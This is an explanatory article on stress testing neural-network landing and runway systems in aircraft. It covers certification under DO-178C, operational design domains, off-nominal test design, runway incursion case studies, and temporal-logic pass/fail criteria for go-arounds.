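# Stress testing learned flight systems with off-nominal and unanticipated cases

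## What a learned flight system is and how aviation software is normally tested

A learned flight system is an aircraft system in which at least one part, the learned component, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. This component is usually a neural network, a program that turns an input such as a camera image into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers for a large set of examples. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists runway-debris detection, airport-sign recognition, taxiing, landing and collision avoidance among the possible uses in aircraft.

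Stress testing puts a learned flight system through ordinary conditions, abnormal conditions, and conditions that neither its training nor its designers covered. The purpose is to find out what the system cannot do before it meets such a case in service. Aviation has a well-established way of doing this for ordinary software, but it depends on engineers having written down what each piece of the software is for.

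### From camera image to aircraft

Some airliners already land themselves using the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio antennas beside the runway that lets the aircraft measure its deviation from the correct path. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, by the Airbus research unit Acubed, reports that Airbus aircraft serve nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have the version that supports a fully automatic landing. A camera-based landing system needs no antennas on the ground and still works when someone jams satellite navigation.

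*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean flew with researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A neural network finds the runway in the full image, and conventional software tracks it from frame to frame. The system then cuts out a 128-by-128-pixel square around the runway, and a second network reduces the square to six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the vanishing point of its edges.

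From there on the software is conventional. One program looks up the runway's width in a database and combines it with the six numbers to compute the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. A filter smooths successive estimates and calculates how far the aircraft is from the intended path. Only the two networks are learned. Engineers fix their weights before flight, so the system does not improve with repeated landings at the same runway.

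Other designs have the network locate known points, typically the four runway corners. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, give the step that follows as a minimisation:

$$\min_{p,R}\ \sum_i \left\| y_i - \mathrm{project}(\xi_i; p, R) \right\|^2$$

Here $y_i$ is where the network places corner $i$ in the image, and $\xi_i$ is the corner's known position on the ground. The solver searches for the aircraft position $p$ and orientation $R$ from which the real corners would appear nearest to the detected ones. The rest of the formula is ordinary geometry, but it magnifies errors in $y_i$. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. At that distance, an error of more than two pixels can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction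 of flight (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*).

The last links are the controller and the aircraft. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The flight management system, a conventional computer, turns the three pairs of numbers into a steering correction. The autopilot carries out the correction, the aircraft moves, and the cameras take new images.

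The tiny network in that example shows what "learned" means. Its developers trained one version only on simulated afternoon images. That version's average squared error, summed over the two outputs, was 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images, although no engineer wrote a rule that made it worse at night.

### Final approach, go-around and runway incursion

Final approach is the last straight descent towards the runway. The aircraft normally follows a glide path sloping at about 3 degrees, losing about 320 feet of height per nautical mile. The FAA's *Section 4. Arrival Procedures* gives 30 to 50 feet as the typical height of the path above the runway threshold, the line where the landing surface begins. The pilot aims for a marked point 300 metres past the threshold.

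The FAA's glossary (2026) defines the decision height as the height at which the pilot must decide, during an approach, either to continue or to execute a missed approach. In a missed approach, which pilots commonly call a go-around, they add power, climb away, and try again or go elsewhere. The decision height on a basic ILS approach is commonly 200 feet. At that height, an aircraft on a 3-degree path is about 1.2 kilometres from the point where the path meets the ground, or roughly 19 seconds away at 120 knots. The autopilot may be flying then, but on such an approach the pilot must take over below 50 feet unless the operator has authorisation for automatic landing.

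The FAA's *Runway Safety* (2009) page defines a runway incursion as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the surface reserved for landing and take-off. The FAA grades incursions from category A, a narrowly avoided collision, to category D, which has no immediate safety consequence. A controller's error, a pilot's mistake, or a stray vehicle or pedestrian can cause one.

Another aircraft might taxi onto the runway while a camera-guided aircraft is on final approach. The outputs that Balduzzi and colleagues list are the runway's identity, the aircraft's position, its deviation from the glide path, the uncertainties and the health of the system. None of these indicates whether the runway is clear, so the networks could produce correct outputs and still guide the aircraft down towards an occupied runway. A pilot on board can look out and decide what to do, but without a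 pilot some other function has to do this. Public training data does little to fill the gap. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) restrict the main task in *LARD*, a widely used set of runway images, to clear daylight and a fully visible runway, which excludes cases where an aircraft hides part of the runway.

### Requirements-based testing under DO-178C

Developers of airborne software follow the DO-178C standard to win a regulator's approval. Safety engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed or gave wrong results. The severity of the outcome determines the function's design assurance level, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect on safety. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

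Developers then write requirements at two levels. High-level requirements set out what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They must maintain traceability, which means keeping records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each line of code back to its requirement.

Paul and colleagues describe a requirement that suits the method well. Their flight management system must announce a failure when the values from all three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A programmer can implement this with a comparison and a counter. A tester who has read only the requirement can write one test where the disagreement lasts nine cycles and the system must not announce a failure, another where it lasts ten, and a third where two of the cameras agree throughout.

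Engineers then check the tests themselves, in two steps described in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017). They first confirm that the tests cover every requirement, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. At level C, every statement must run. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a behaviour that nobody asked for. According to AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by aircraft manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, the two steps together support the claims that the software does what its developers intended and that it does nothing else.

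### Where the method loses its grip

A network can have a good high-level requirement. In the runway-alignment system, the camera unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, and testers can check whether it does. But even this very small network has about 2,300 weights, and because training set them all together, no engineer can identify which ones handle shadows or a worn centreline. Dmitriev and colleagues call this the traceability issue and conclude that developers cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives for such a model.

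Paul and colleagues respond by applying the low-level requirement to the training data, which must include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Engineers can check this requirement, but it covers only variations that somebody already knew about. AVSI judged that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because nobody can guarantee that the set is complete or even representative.

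Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. A network's code is a short series of multiplications and additions, and practically all of it runs whatever the image contains. Differences in behaviour come from the weights, which coverage tools do not measure. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input exercised 100% of the code.

How much this matters depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can satisfy every objective at level D, largely because the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements there. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the attempt to level C, where traceability is already an obstacle, but excludes structural coverage of the network from its scope. Paul and colleagues assume level A for their runway-alignment system because bad steering at landing speed could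 be catastrophic. The existing method therefore works best for networks whose failure would do little harm. The European regulator, EASA, has proposed separate guidance for machine learning.

Aircraft designers often run the same software on several independent computers. This redundancy protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the software. Designers accept this because DO-178C gives them confidence in the software. AVSI points out that this reasoning may not hold for a learned component. If three cameras feed three copies of one network, the copies may well give the same wrong answer, in which case the ten-cycle alarm would not go off.

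In practice, testers are left with running the network on images held back from training and counting the errors. This is not enough on its own. For airliners, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone, testers would need about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Valentin and colleagues (2026) describe another problem, which more hours would not fix. Testers cannot tell from a good score on held-out images whether a network has learned the shape of a runway or relies on some accidental feature of the images.

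### Black-box, white-box and closed-loop tests

Stress testers therefore look for failures instead of accumulating successes. In black-box testing, they choose inputs and observe outputs without using knowledge of the system's internal structure, as in the nine-cycle and ten-cycle tests above. White-box testing uses that structure, as structural coverage does.

For a neural network, the most ambitious white-box method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the output stays within bounds for every input in a given range. AVSI described one such tool that worked on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 internal units. Networks that process images are far larger, and even a simple one for recognising handwritten digits may have about 630,000 units. Faster tools had appeared by 2020, but none had yet been proven on real systems. In a 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues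 argue for black-box analysis because formal methods, though they give guarantees, often need strong assumptions and scale badly, while sampled flights can expose failures in complex systems and yield an estimate of how probable they are. Such analysis was an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

Testers must also decide whether to test the learned component alone or together with the controller and the aircraft. To test the component alone, they can show it single images and measure the error in each. In a closed-loop test of the whole system, each output steers the aircraft, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image. A large error in one frame may then do no harm because a filter smooths it out, but a small error that is always in the same direction may carry the aircraft off the centreline, even though each image would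 have passed on its own.

Some failures appear only as a system runs over time, so tests on still images can't reveal them. During Daedalean's flight tests, the pilot made deliberate sharp turns on the approach, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the lapse to a slow onboard computer that could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software extrapolated the runway's position in the image, and in a sharp turn it extrapolated wrongly.

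A flight simulator such as X-Plane can stand in for the aircraft in a test loop. It simulates the flight dynamics and the airports and renders the camera view, in whatever weather and at whatever time of day the tester chooses. It also provides the aircraft's true position at every moment, so the tester can check each position estimate against it. Testers can also simulate approaches too erratic to ask of a test pilot, as Acubed did to widen its training data.

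Real flights still reveal cases that simulation can miss. While Daedalean's aircraft was cruising between two airports, the system briefly tracked a river as a runway because two bridges across it resembled the ends of a runway. Testers would have found this error in a simulator only if its scenery included a similar river.

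## Nominal, off-nominal and never-before-seen conditions

In a nominal condition, operations follow standard procedure and everything works as planned. In an off-nominal condition, something unexpected happens, from a small deviation to the failure of a whole system. A never-before-seen case is a type of situation absent from the training data, the designers' list of hazards, or both. This term describes how people prepared, whereas "nominal" and "off-nominal" describe how the operation is going. A new image of a familiar situation is not a never-before-seen case, because every image the camera takes in service is new and training is meant to prepare the network for such images.

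A condition can be both nominal and never-before-seen. Daedalean's system mistook a river for a runway during a routine cruise, and the developers had evidently not prepared it for the river. An engine failure, by contrast, is off-nominal, but designers plan for it and pilots rehearse it.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who build a learned component specify in advance the conditions in which it should work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The idea came from self-driving cars, and EASA adapted it to aviation in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper contains a first set of objectives for developers and is not yet binding regulation. It defines an ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution. For a landing camera, one parameter might be the time of day, and the ODD would include the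 permitted hours and how often each occurs.

EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions that the whole system faces, including non-normal and emergency conditions. The system may therefore have to handle an off-nominal condition even if the engineers did not design the network for it.

Writing an ODD is difficult because the parameters depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parameters and their ranges from the relations among them. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and the visibility. Experts can often state the ranges easily, but some of the relations are almost impossible to define beforehand. The paper proposes deriving the ODD from recorded data instead, though the result then depends on which conditions were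 recorded. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA requires these definitions but gives no further guidance on how to produce them.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an ODD with four conditions for a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The runway must have distinctive markings. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The whole runway must be in the image and unobstructed. The landing must take place in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

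The approach cone is a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It may roll or yaw by up to 10 degrees in either direction, and its nose may point anywhere from level to 8 degrees down.

Dario and colleagues compared this cone with the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, the runway dataset of Ducoffe and colleagues. Only 7,868 of them, about 64%, fell inside it. They removed the rest before training, but could not check the weather or lighting, which the dataset does not record. A written domain can differ considerably from the data available to train a network for the same task.

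### Edge cases, corner cases, outliers and unfamiliar inputs

Several terms in EASA's glossary are easy to confuse with "off-nominal" or "never-before-seen". The examples below are for a runway-finding network with the approach cone just described.

| Term | EASA's definition, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A situation that is rare on one ODD parameter | The aircraft rolls by 9 degrees, which few approaches involve |
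| Corner case | A situation that is rare on each of at least two ODD parameters | The aircraft rolls by 9 degrees and yaws by 9 degrees |
| Outlier | Data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter | The aircraft rolls by 12 degrees |
| Inlier | A wrong value that falls inside the ODD because of a data error | Someone records a 12-degree roll as 2 degrees |
| Novelty | Data inside the ODD as written, which a missing parameter would have placed outside | Oil covers part of the lens, and the ODD has no parameter for the state of the lens |
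| Out-of-distribution data | Data from a different distribution than the training data | The network receives images from a new type of camera |

Edge cases are defined by rarity, so a value in the middle of a range qualifies if it seldom occurs. Edge cases and corner cases normally belong to the ODD, so the network has to handle them. EASA makes an exception for what it calls infeasible corner cases, which are combinations that are not part of the intended function and therefore lie outside the ODD.

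Of these terms, "nominal" varies most in meaning. EASA applies it to data points inside the ODD, excluding inliers, edge cases, corner cases and points where the mathematics breaks down. A routine landing at an unusual hour may therefore not count as nominal data, although any pilot would call the landing nominal. Using "nominal data" for EASA's sense and "nominal condition" for the pilot's helps avoid confusion.

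"Out-of-distribution" also has a wide and a narrow use. Machine-learning researchers generally apply it to any input that does not come from the distribution of the training data. Dario and colleagues restrict it to inputs still inside the ODD, so that it does not overlap with violations of the ODD. They also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. A covariate shift changes the appearance of the image but not its content, as when the light or the sensor is different. A semantic shift changes the content, for example because a new kind of object appears.

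A network does not necessarily fail on an input that has one of these labels. Dario and colleagues use "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a network is correct, and the boundary of this set follows neither the ODD nor the training distribution. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. Testers can use the labels to decide where to look, but they can find failures only by running tests.

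### How off-nominal testing began

The case for off-nominal testing predates learned flight systems. In 2001, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued that engineers should test software under unexpected conditions as well as expected ones. She noted that software requirements usually avoid stating what the software should not do, and that some industry standards forbid such negative requirements. Foyle, Newman and Hooey explain in *Test and Evaluation of Visionic Systems* that this is because nobody can verify a negative requirement without infinite testing.

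A few tests can show whether the alarm for disagreeing cameras works in the runway-alignment system of Paul and colleagues, but no finite number can show that a landing system will never guide an aircraft towards an occupied runway, because testers would have to try every kind of obstruction in every position and every light. If engineers leave out requirements of the second kind, the specification covers nominal behaviour well but off-nominal behaviour only in part. Leveson considered this gap a factor in aviation and space accidents. A training set collected from ordinary landings has much the same gap.

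Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, turned Leveson's argument into a method for simulator tests with human pilots. They worked on cockpit displays for taxiing at NASA's Ames Research Center and wanted to prevent systems from doing well in the laboratory but falling short in service. In discussions with system engineers, they had repeatedly encountered two faulty philosophies of test design.

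One engineer mainly wanted to demonstrate the benefits of a new system. The engineer agreed that off-nominal events were important, but feared that they would contaminate the nominal data. On this view, an off-nominal event can only go into the last trial. The designers of two alerting systems made the opposite mistake. They wanted to see how users responded to alerts, so they put an alert into every trial for one system and into about 90% of trials for the other. They regarded trials without an alert as a waste of simulator time.

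Foyle and Hooey saw some value in both concerns. Nominal data needs protection, and off-nominal events produce many of the interesting findings. But a single off-nominal trial reveals little about off-nominal conditions in general, and a pilot who receives an alert on nearly every run will wait for the next one.

### Foyle and Hooey's method

Their solution was to make about 80–90% of the trials nominal and 10–20% off-nominal. Pilots then come to expect the system to work, and they use it as they would in service instead of looking for faults. The right proportions probably depend on how severe the events are.

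The nominal trials also serve as a control. If a pilot performs as well just before an off-nominal event as in the nominal trials, the pilot was paying attention, and the event probably caused any decline that follows. Testers can then measure the effect. In Foyle and Hooey's illustration, a 500-foot patch of fog slows a taxiing aircraft from 15 to 12 knots, a drop of 20%.

To choose the events, Foyle and Hooey asked focus groups of experts and future users for examples in four classes and had them rate how critical each was. They then looked for psychological weaknesses that several examples had in common, such as complacency, and designed events that would expose them. Their two taxiing experiments included an event from each class:

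- **Unexpected changes in the environment or operations.** Stop lights appeared on the taxiway without warning, and the pilot had to brake almost as hard as in an emergency.
- **Interactions with other people.** A controller cleared the aircraft to taxi to the wrong concourse.
- **Interactions with other equipment.** Surveillance equipment missed another aircraft, so the cockpit's moving map did not show it before it crossed in front of the pilot.
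- **Failures of the system under test.** The captain's head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight information against the outside view, gave an incorrect route that contradicted the map both pilots could see.

They also rated how much each event would disrupt the pilot and the trials that followed. They rated the wrong clearance low because controllers often amend clearances in normal operations, and the stop lights and the unseen aircraft moderate. They rated the contradictory routes high because these could start an argument in the cockpit and destroy the crew's trust in the display. One first officer did sharply tell the captain to communicate more.

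The main trials included events of low or moderate disruptiveness. When a trial contained two of these events, the milder one came first. The highly disruptive event came only in a single final trial, so it could not compromise later data.

Practice before the experiment needed similar care. Foyle and Hooey showed pilots the stop lights in advance, because the lights are not standard and a pilot might not know to brake for them. They advised against practising with an aircraft that cuts across the pilot's route, because any pilot knows to brake for one, and pilots who saw more than two or three in a day would start to watch for the next.

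### The surprise on the last trial

The same reasoning explains the design of a 1995 experiment by Christopher Wickens and Jeffry Long, who put another aircraft on the runway only in the last trial. This made the aircraft, in Foyle and Hooey's words, "truly surprising". If it had appeared earlier, pilots would have changed how they scanned the scene, and no later incursion could have surprised them.

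*Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1993), a thesis written under Wickens, describes an experiment in which 32 pilots flew instrument approaches in a high-fidelity simulator. The flight information appeared head-up in half of the trials and lower down, among the instruments, in the other half. Each pilot met one unexpected event in the outside scene.

*Allocation of Attention with Head-Up Displays* reports that studies had consistently found that head-up displays help pilots hold their flight path and detect expected events. But Wickens and Long found that pilots responded more slowly with the head-up display when there was an unexpected aircraft on the runway. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), an aircraft moved onto the runway from a taxiway after many practice landings, and some pilots continued to land as if it were not there.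 Without a surprise trial, researchers would have seen the display's benefits and missed this danger.

Each pilot can be surprised only once, so this design produces little data. Thirty-two pilots produce thirty-two observations, and because Long also compared two sets of symbols, an even split would leave eight for each combination of symbols and display position. Foyle and Hooey accept that such data often cannot support comparisons between test conditions, and they value the final trial mainly for observations that might prompt further research. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) later combined simulator studies to analyse how often pilots missed off-nominal events, with expectancy as one of the factors, but still listed small sample size among its limitations.

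### What carries over to a frozen network

If a network's weights stay fixed after development and testers reset the rest of the system between runs, the network processes the hundredth aircraft on the runway exactly as it processed the first, whereas a pilot who has met one will look out for another. Testers can therefore repeat the event thousands of times with small variations, which solves the problem of too few observations. They also don't need to limit off-nominal runs or save the most disruptive event until the end, because earlier runs don't affect how the network responds to later ones.

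Testers still need nominal runs for comparison. In a simulator, they can fly the same approach twice and have another aircraft taxi onto the runway in only one of the runs. If the position estimates drift equally in both, the other aircraft is not the cause. Nominal runs also expose a system that is too cautious. A landing system that went around on every approach would pass any test in which the runway was always occupied.

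Developers' expectations can still affect the test, even if the network has none. Once testers report a failure, developers can add similar images to the training set and retrain the network. Repeating the original test then measures how well the network learned those images, rather than how it copes with something new. The closest equivalent of the surprise trial is a set of cases that testers keep from the developers, which works only until the developers learn what is in it.

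Keeping individual images secret is not enough if the developers have others that are nearly the same. Dario and colleagues split their data by runway, with 22 runways for training and five for validation, because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. Their test images showed 79 other runways.

Foyle and Hooey's method applies fully when a pilot supervises the network. A pilot who has watched hundreds of faultless automatic approaches may well react slowly when one goes wrong, and a test full of failures would hide this. The second issue of EASA's paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so how people react to rare failures matters for every system within its scope. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

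### New to the network, the designers or the testers

An aircraft on the runway is new to a network that trained only on clear runways, even though the designers know about runway incursions and may have left them out of the training data on purpose. Conversely, photographs from a busy airport might include mowing tractors beside the runway that no engineer listed as a hazard. The network would then have trained on tractors without anyone knowing what it learned from them.

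Engineers can check whether a known hazard appears in the training data and collect more images if it does not, but they cannot do this for a hazard that nobody has listed. EASA defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under "all foreseeable conditions", a wording that leaves out whatever the designers failed to foresee. Its term "novelty" covers some of these cases, but only once somebody notices that the ODD lacks a parameter. Engineers can then analyse the case and decide whether to extend the domain.

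An independent test team is useful partly because it may think of hazards that the designers overlooked. But testers cannot script a case that they have not thought of either. Such a case can come up only in some other way, such as during an automatic search through combinations of conditions or a real flight.

### Two hard cases

On a clear afternoon, the shadow of a building may fall across a runway. Pilots see this all the time and would call it nominal. It also satisfies the ODD of Dario and colleagues, since the weather is clear, it is daylight and the shadow does not hide the runway. But if the developers collected their images around midday, the training data lack long shadows, so this one is a covariate shift. Shadows have misled a network that steers an aircraft during taxiing. Testers who concentrated on emergencies would overlook this case. Conversely, a radio failure during the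 approach is off-nominal for the crew but leaves the camera image unchanged.

The same ODD allows another aircraft to wait beside the runway during final approach. If that aircraft taxis onto the runway and hides part of the surface from the camera, the runway is no longer fully visible, so the scene falls outside the domain and the image is an outlier in EASA's terms. If the engineers had not thought to include a visibility condition, the same image would be a novelty, although the network would respond to it identically. The boundary is also imprecise because the definition sets no minimum for how much of the runway must be hidden. From 3 nautical miles, a small aircraft at the far end may hide only a few pixels.

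Excluding the occupied runway from the ODD is reasonable because it avoids promising performance that nobody has demonstrated, but testers who stay within the ODD will never try the case. An automatic check may not detect that the system has left its domain, either. The monitor that Dario and colleagues built to enforce the ODD checks only the aircraft's position and orientation, and both can be perfect while another aircraft is on the runway. The whole landing system still has to handle this case because its operational domain includes emergencies. Testers therefore need to run it on the complete system, with a precise statement of what the system should do when the runway is no longer clear.

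## What counts as a failure: an aircraft taxiing onto the runway during final approach

To test whether a system avoids landing on another aircraft, engineers have to state what the system should do, on what evidence, and by when. They need these criteria to score a run as a pass or a fail.

### Finding the runway, judging that it is clear, and going around

During a camera-guided landing in traffic, the system has to find the runway and judge whether it is clear. If it is not, the system has to decide to go around while there is still time.

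Daedalean's system only finds the runway. A network that locates the four runway corners is even meant to give the same answer whether the runway is empty or has an airliner on it, so a test that scores only the corners would give a perfect score to an approach that ends in a collision. Even a correct warning that the runway is occupied helps only if a pilot or an autopilot acts on it.

A test can also include an intruder without checking whether the system detects it. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated a small tiltrotor aircraft landing on a rooftop pad. In two of their five scenarios, a larger aircraft stayed motionless 31 metres above the pad. In one of the two, a learned detector had to find the pad while the intruder blocked the camera's view of it. However, the simulator gave the path planner the intruder's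 exact position.

Bansal and colleagues used ten simulated landings per scenario to calculate the region the aircraft could reach, and this region did not touch the intruder. They had narrowed the starting positions so that the aircraft always passed the intruder on the same side, because otherwise the calculated region would have wrongly included the intruder. The result is some evidence that the planner and the controller can steer around an obstacle whose position they know. The study deliberately left out detection, so it doesn't show whether the system would notice an obstacle.

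### Incursions at Austin, JFK and LaGuardia

Investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) provide realistic timings for the runway scenario. The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024) describes a Boeing 767 approaching Austin, Texas, in dense fog on 4 February 2023. When the 767 was 3.9 miles from the threshold, the controller cleared a Boeing 737 to take off from the same runway. The 737 was still on the taxiway, but he expected it to be gone in time. The 767 was 1.5 miles away when the 737 lined up on the runway, where it stood still for 19 seconds while its crew ran up the engines. The 767's first officer saw a light and then a silhouette from a height of about 150 feet, and the captain went around. At their closest, the aircraft were 150 to 170 feet apart.

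The 737 had permission to be on the runway. Aircraft routinely take off ahead of another that is landing, provided the two stay far enough apart, which in this case meant 2 miles. A test therefore cannot treat every aircraft on the runway as a reason to go around, because the danger depends on how close the landing aircraft is and whether the other will leave the runway in time.

Three weeks earlier, at New York's JFK airport, a Boeing 777 crossed the wrong runway just as a Boeing 737 began its take-off roll there. The controller cancelled the take-off clearance and the 737's crew stopped, according to the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff*. The right response was to brake, so a specification written for go-arounds would not fit this case.

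Honeywell reused both events as test cases for SURF-A, a cockpit warning system that is not learned. It uses GPS and ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. Plane & Pilot's *Honeywell Demonstrates SURF-A Runway Incursion Avoidance Tech* describes a demonstration in which a Boeing 757 approached an airport in clear weather while a business jet stood on the runway. A voice warned of traffic about 30 seconds before the planned landing and again at about 15 seconds. In the take-off test, the jet crossed so far down the runway that it was hard to see from the cockpit.

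The same article puts the 767 at Austin less than a mile out when the controller cleared the 737 for take-off. A test built on that distance instead of the NTSB's 3.9 miles would give a detector far less time than the real event did.

The collision at LaGuardia on 22 March 2026 is a harder case. A CRJ-900 regional jet landed at night and hit a fire truck that the controller had cleared to cross the runway, and both pilots died. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the controller cleared the truck 13 seconds before the jet touched down, and the truck began to move 3 seconds later. By touchdown, the truck had passed the hold-short line, the marking where traffic must wait for permission to enter. It reached the runway 5 seconds after touchdown, and the jet hit it about 2 seconds later.

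The runway was therefore clear of the truck throughout the approach. A function that reported only what was on the runway would have been right until the jet was braking with reverse thrust. To prevent the collision, the system would have had to treat a truck moving towards the runway as a reason to go around.

LaGuardia's controllers had a surveillance display that warns of such conflicts. It gave no alert because none of the seven emergency vehicles carried a transponder, a device that identifies a vehicle to surveillance equipment. The display showed the group as two radar targets and could not track the truck reliably. SURF-A would presumably have had trouble too, since the truck was not broadcasting its position. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Phoenix plans to study SURF-A in ground vehicles, where it would warn the driver.

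### Seconds and pixels

At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 72 metres a second. One nautical mile (1,852 metres) from touchdown, it has about 26 seconds left. At the 200-foot decision height, it has about 1,160 metres left, or about 16 seconds.

An intruder 36 metres across, roughly the size of a Boeing 737, spans about 1.1 degrees (36/1,852 radians) at one nautical mile. Its width in pixels depends on the camera. Kramer, Bailey and Prinzel, in *Commercial Flight Crew Decision-Making during Low-Visibility Approach Operations*, simulated an infrared camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 20 pixels per degree. With that camera, the intruder would be about 22 pixels wide at one nautical mile and 35 pixels wide at the 200-foot point. If the same 640 pixels covered twice the angle, both widths would halve. A camera with 4,000 pixels across the original angle would show the intruder about 140 pixels wide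 at one nautical mile, but this helps only if the software does not shrink the image before the network processes it.

Width alone overstates the distance at which the intruder can be recognised. The tail of the 737 at Austin stood 12.5 metres high, which spans only 8 pixels in the infrared camera's image at one nautical mile. Kramer and colleagues assumed that a person needs about 10 pixels to recognise an object, so the intruder is wide enough to recognise from more than 2 nautical miles away, but not tall enough until about 1.4 kilometres, or 20 seconds before touchdown. A network may need more or fewer pixels than a person, so testers have to measure how many it needs.

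Kramer and colleagues also tested whether pilots would notice an obstruction. Twelve airline crews flew about forty approaches each in a simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center, with the infrared image on a head-up display and on a screen beside the second pilot. On two of these, a vehicle (first a baggage cart, then a fire truck) stood about 850 feet past the threshold. The researchers kept these events rare and unannounced, citing Foyle and Hooey's method.

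Eleven of the twelve crews missed the cart. All twelve saw the fire truck and went around, but only below 50 feet, about 4 seconds from touchdown. The cart always came first, so some crews may have been more alert when the truck appeared, though the truck's size and flashing beacon are a simpler explanation for why they saw it.

Crews noticed only one of the 24 vehicles through the infrared image. The vehicles were visible in the image, but symbols on the head-up display largely covered them, and the second pilot spent at least 86% of the time below 200 feet looking out of the window. Kramer and colleagues conclude that adding enhanced vision may not improve how well crews detect incursions unless designers tailor it to that purpose. The symbols would not block a network's view, but this experiment does not show how well a network would detect vehicles in the same infrared images.

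### From a sentence to a robustness value

Suppose an aircraft is approaching at 140 knots. Twenty seconds before its planned touchdown, another aircraft's nose crosses the edge of the runway and stays there. The specification can then be a single sentence: the system must command a go-around at least 16 seconds before the planned touchdown. This gives the system 4 seconds to issue the command, until the approaching aircraft passes through 200 feet.

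Signal temporal logic is a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are **F** ("finally"), which means that a condition must be true at some time within a stated interval, and **G** ("globally"), which means that it must be true throughout the interval.

Let $t$ be the number of seconds since the intruder entered the runway. Let $u(t)$ be the number of seconds left until the planned touchdown if the system is commanding a go-around at time $t$, and zero if it is not. The specification becomes:

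$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,(u \ge 16)$$

The system must be commanding a go-around at some time in the 20 seconds after the intruder enters, with at least 16 seconds left.

The robustness value turns this yes-or-no statement into a number. For the comparison $u \ge 16$, the value at any moment is $u - 16$. For **F**, testers take the largest value in the interval, since one good moment is enough. For **G**, they take the smallest, since one bad moment breaks the rule. Here this gives:

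$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 20} u(t) - 16$$

If the detector needs 3 seconds and the go-around command follows at once, 17 seconds are left and the run passes with a robustness value of +1, a margin of one second. A detector that needs 5 seconds leaves 15, so the run fails with a value of −1. If the system never commands a go-around, $u$ stays at zero and the value is −16. NASA's crews, who went around with about 4 seconds left, would have scored about −12 or worse.

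The same system can pass or fail this scenario depending on when the intruder enters, so a single test flight could give either result. Suppose that a traffic detector processes one image every 1.4 seconds, as Daedalean's runway finder did on its slow computer, and that the system requires three detections in a row before accepting them. If the intruder enters just before an image, the third detection comes after about 2.8 seconds and the run passes with 1.2 seconds to spare, but if it enters just after an image, the third detection comes after about 4.2 seconds and the run fails by 0.2 seconds.

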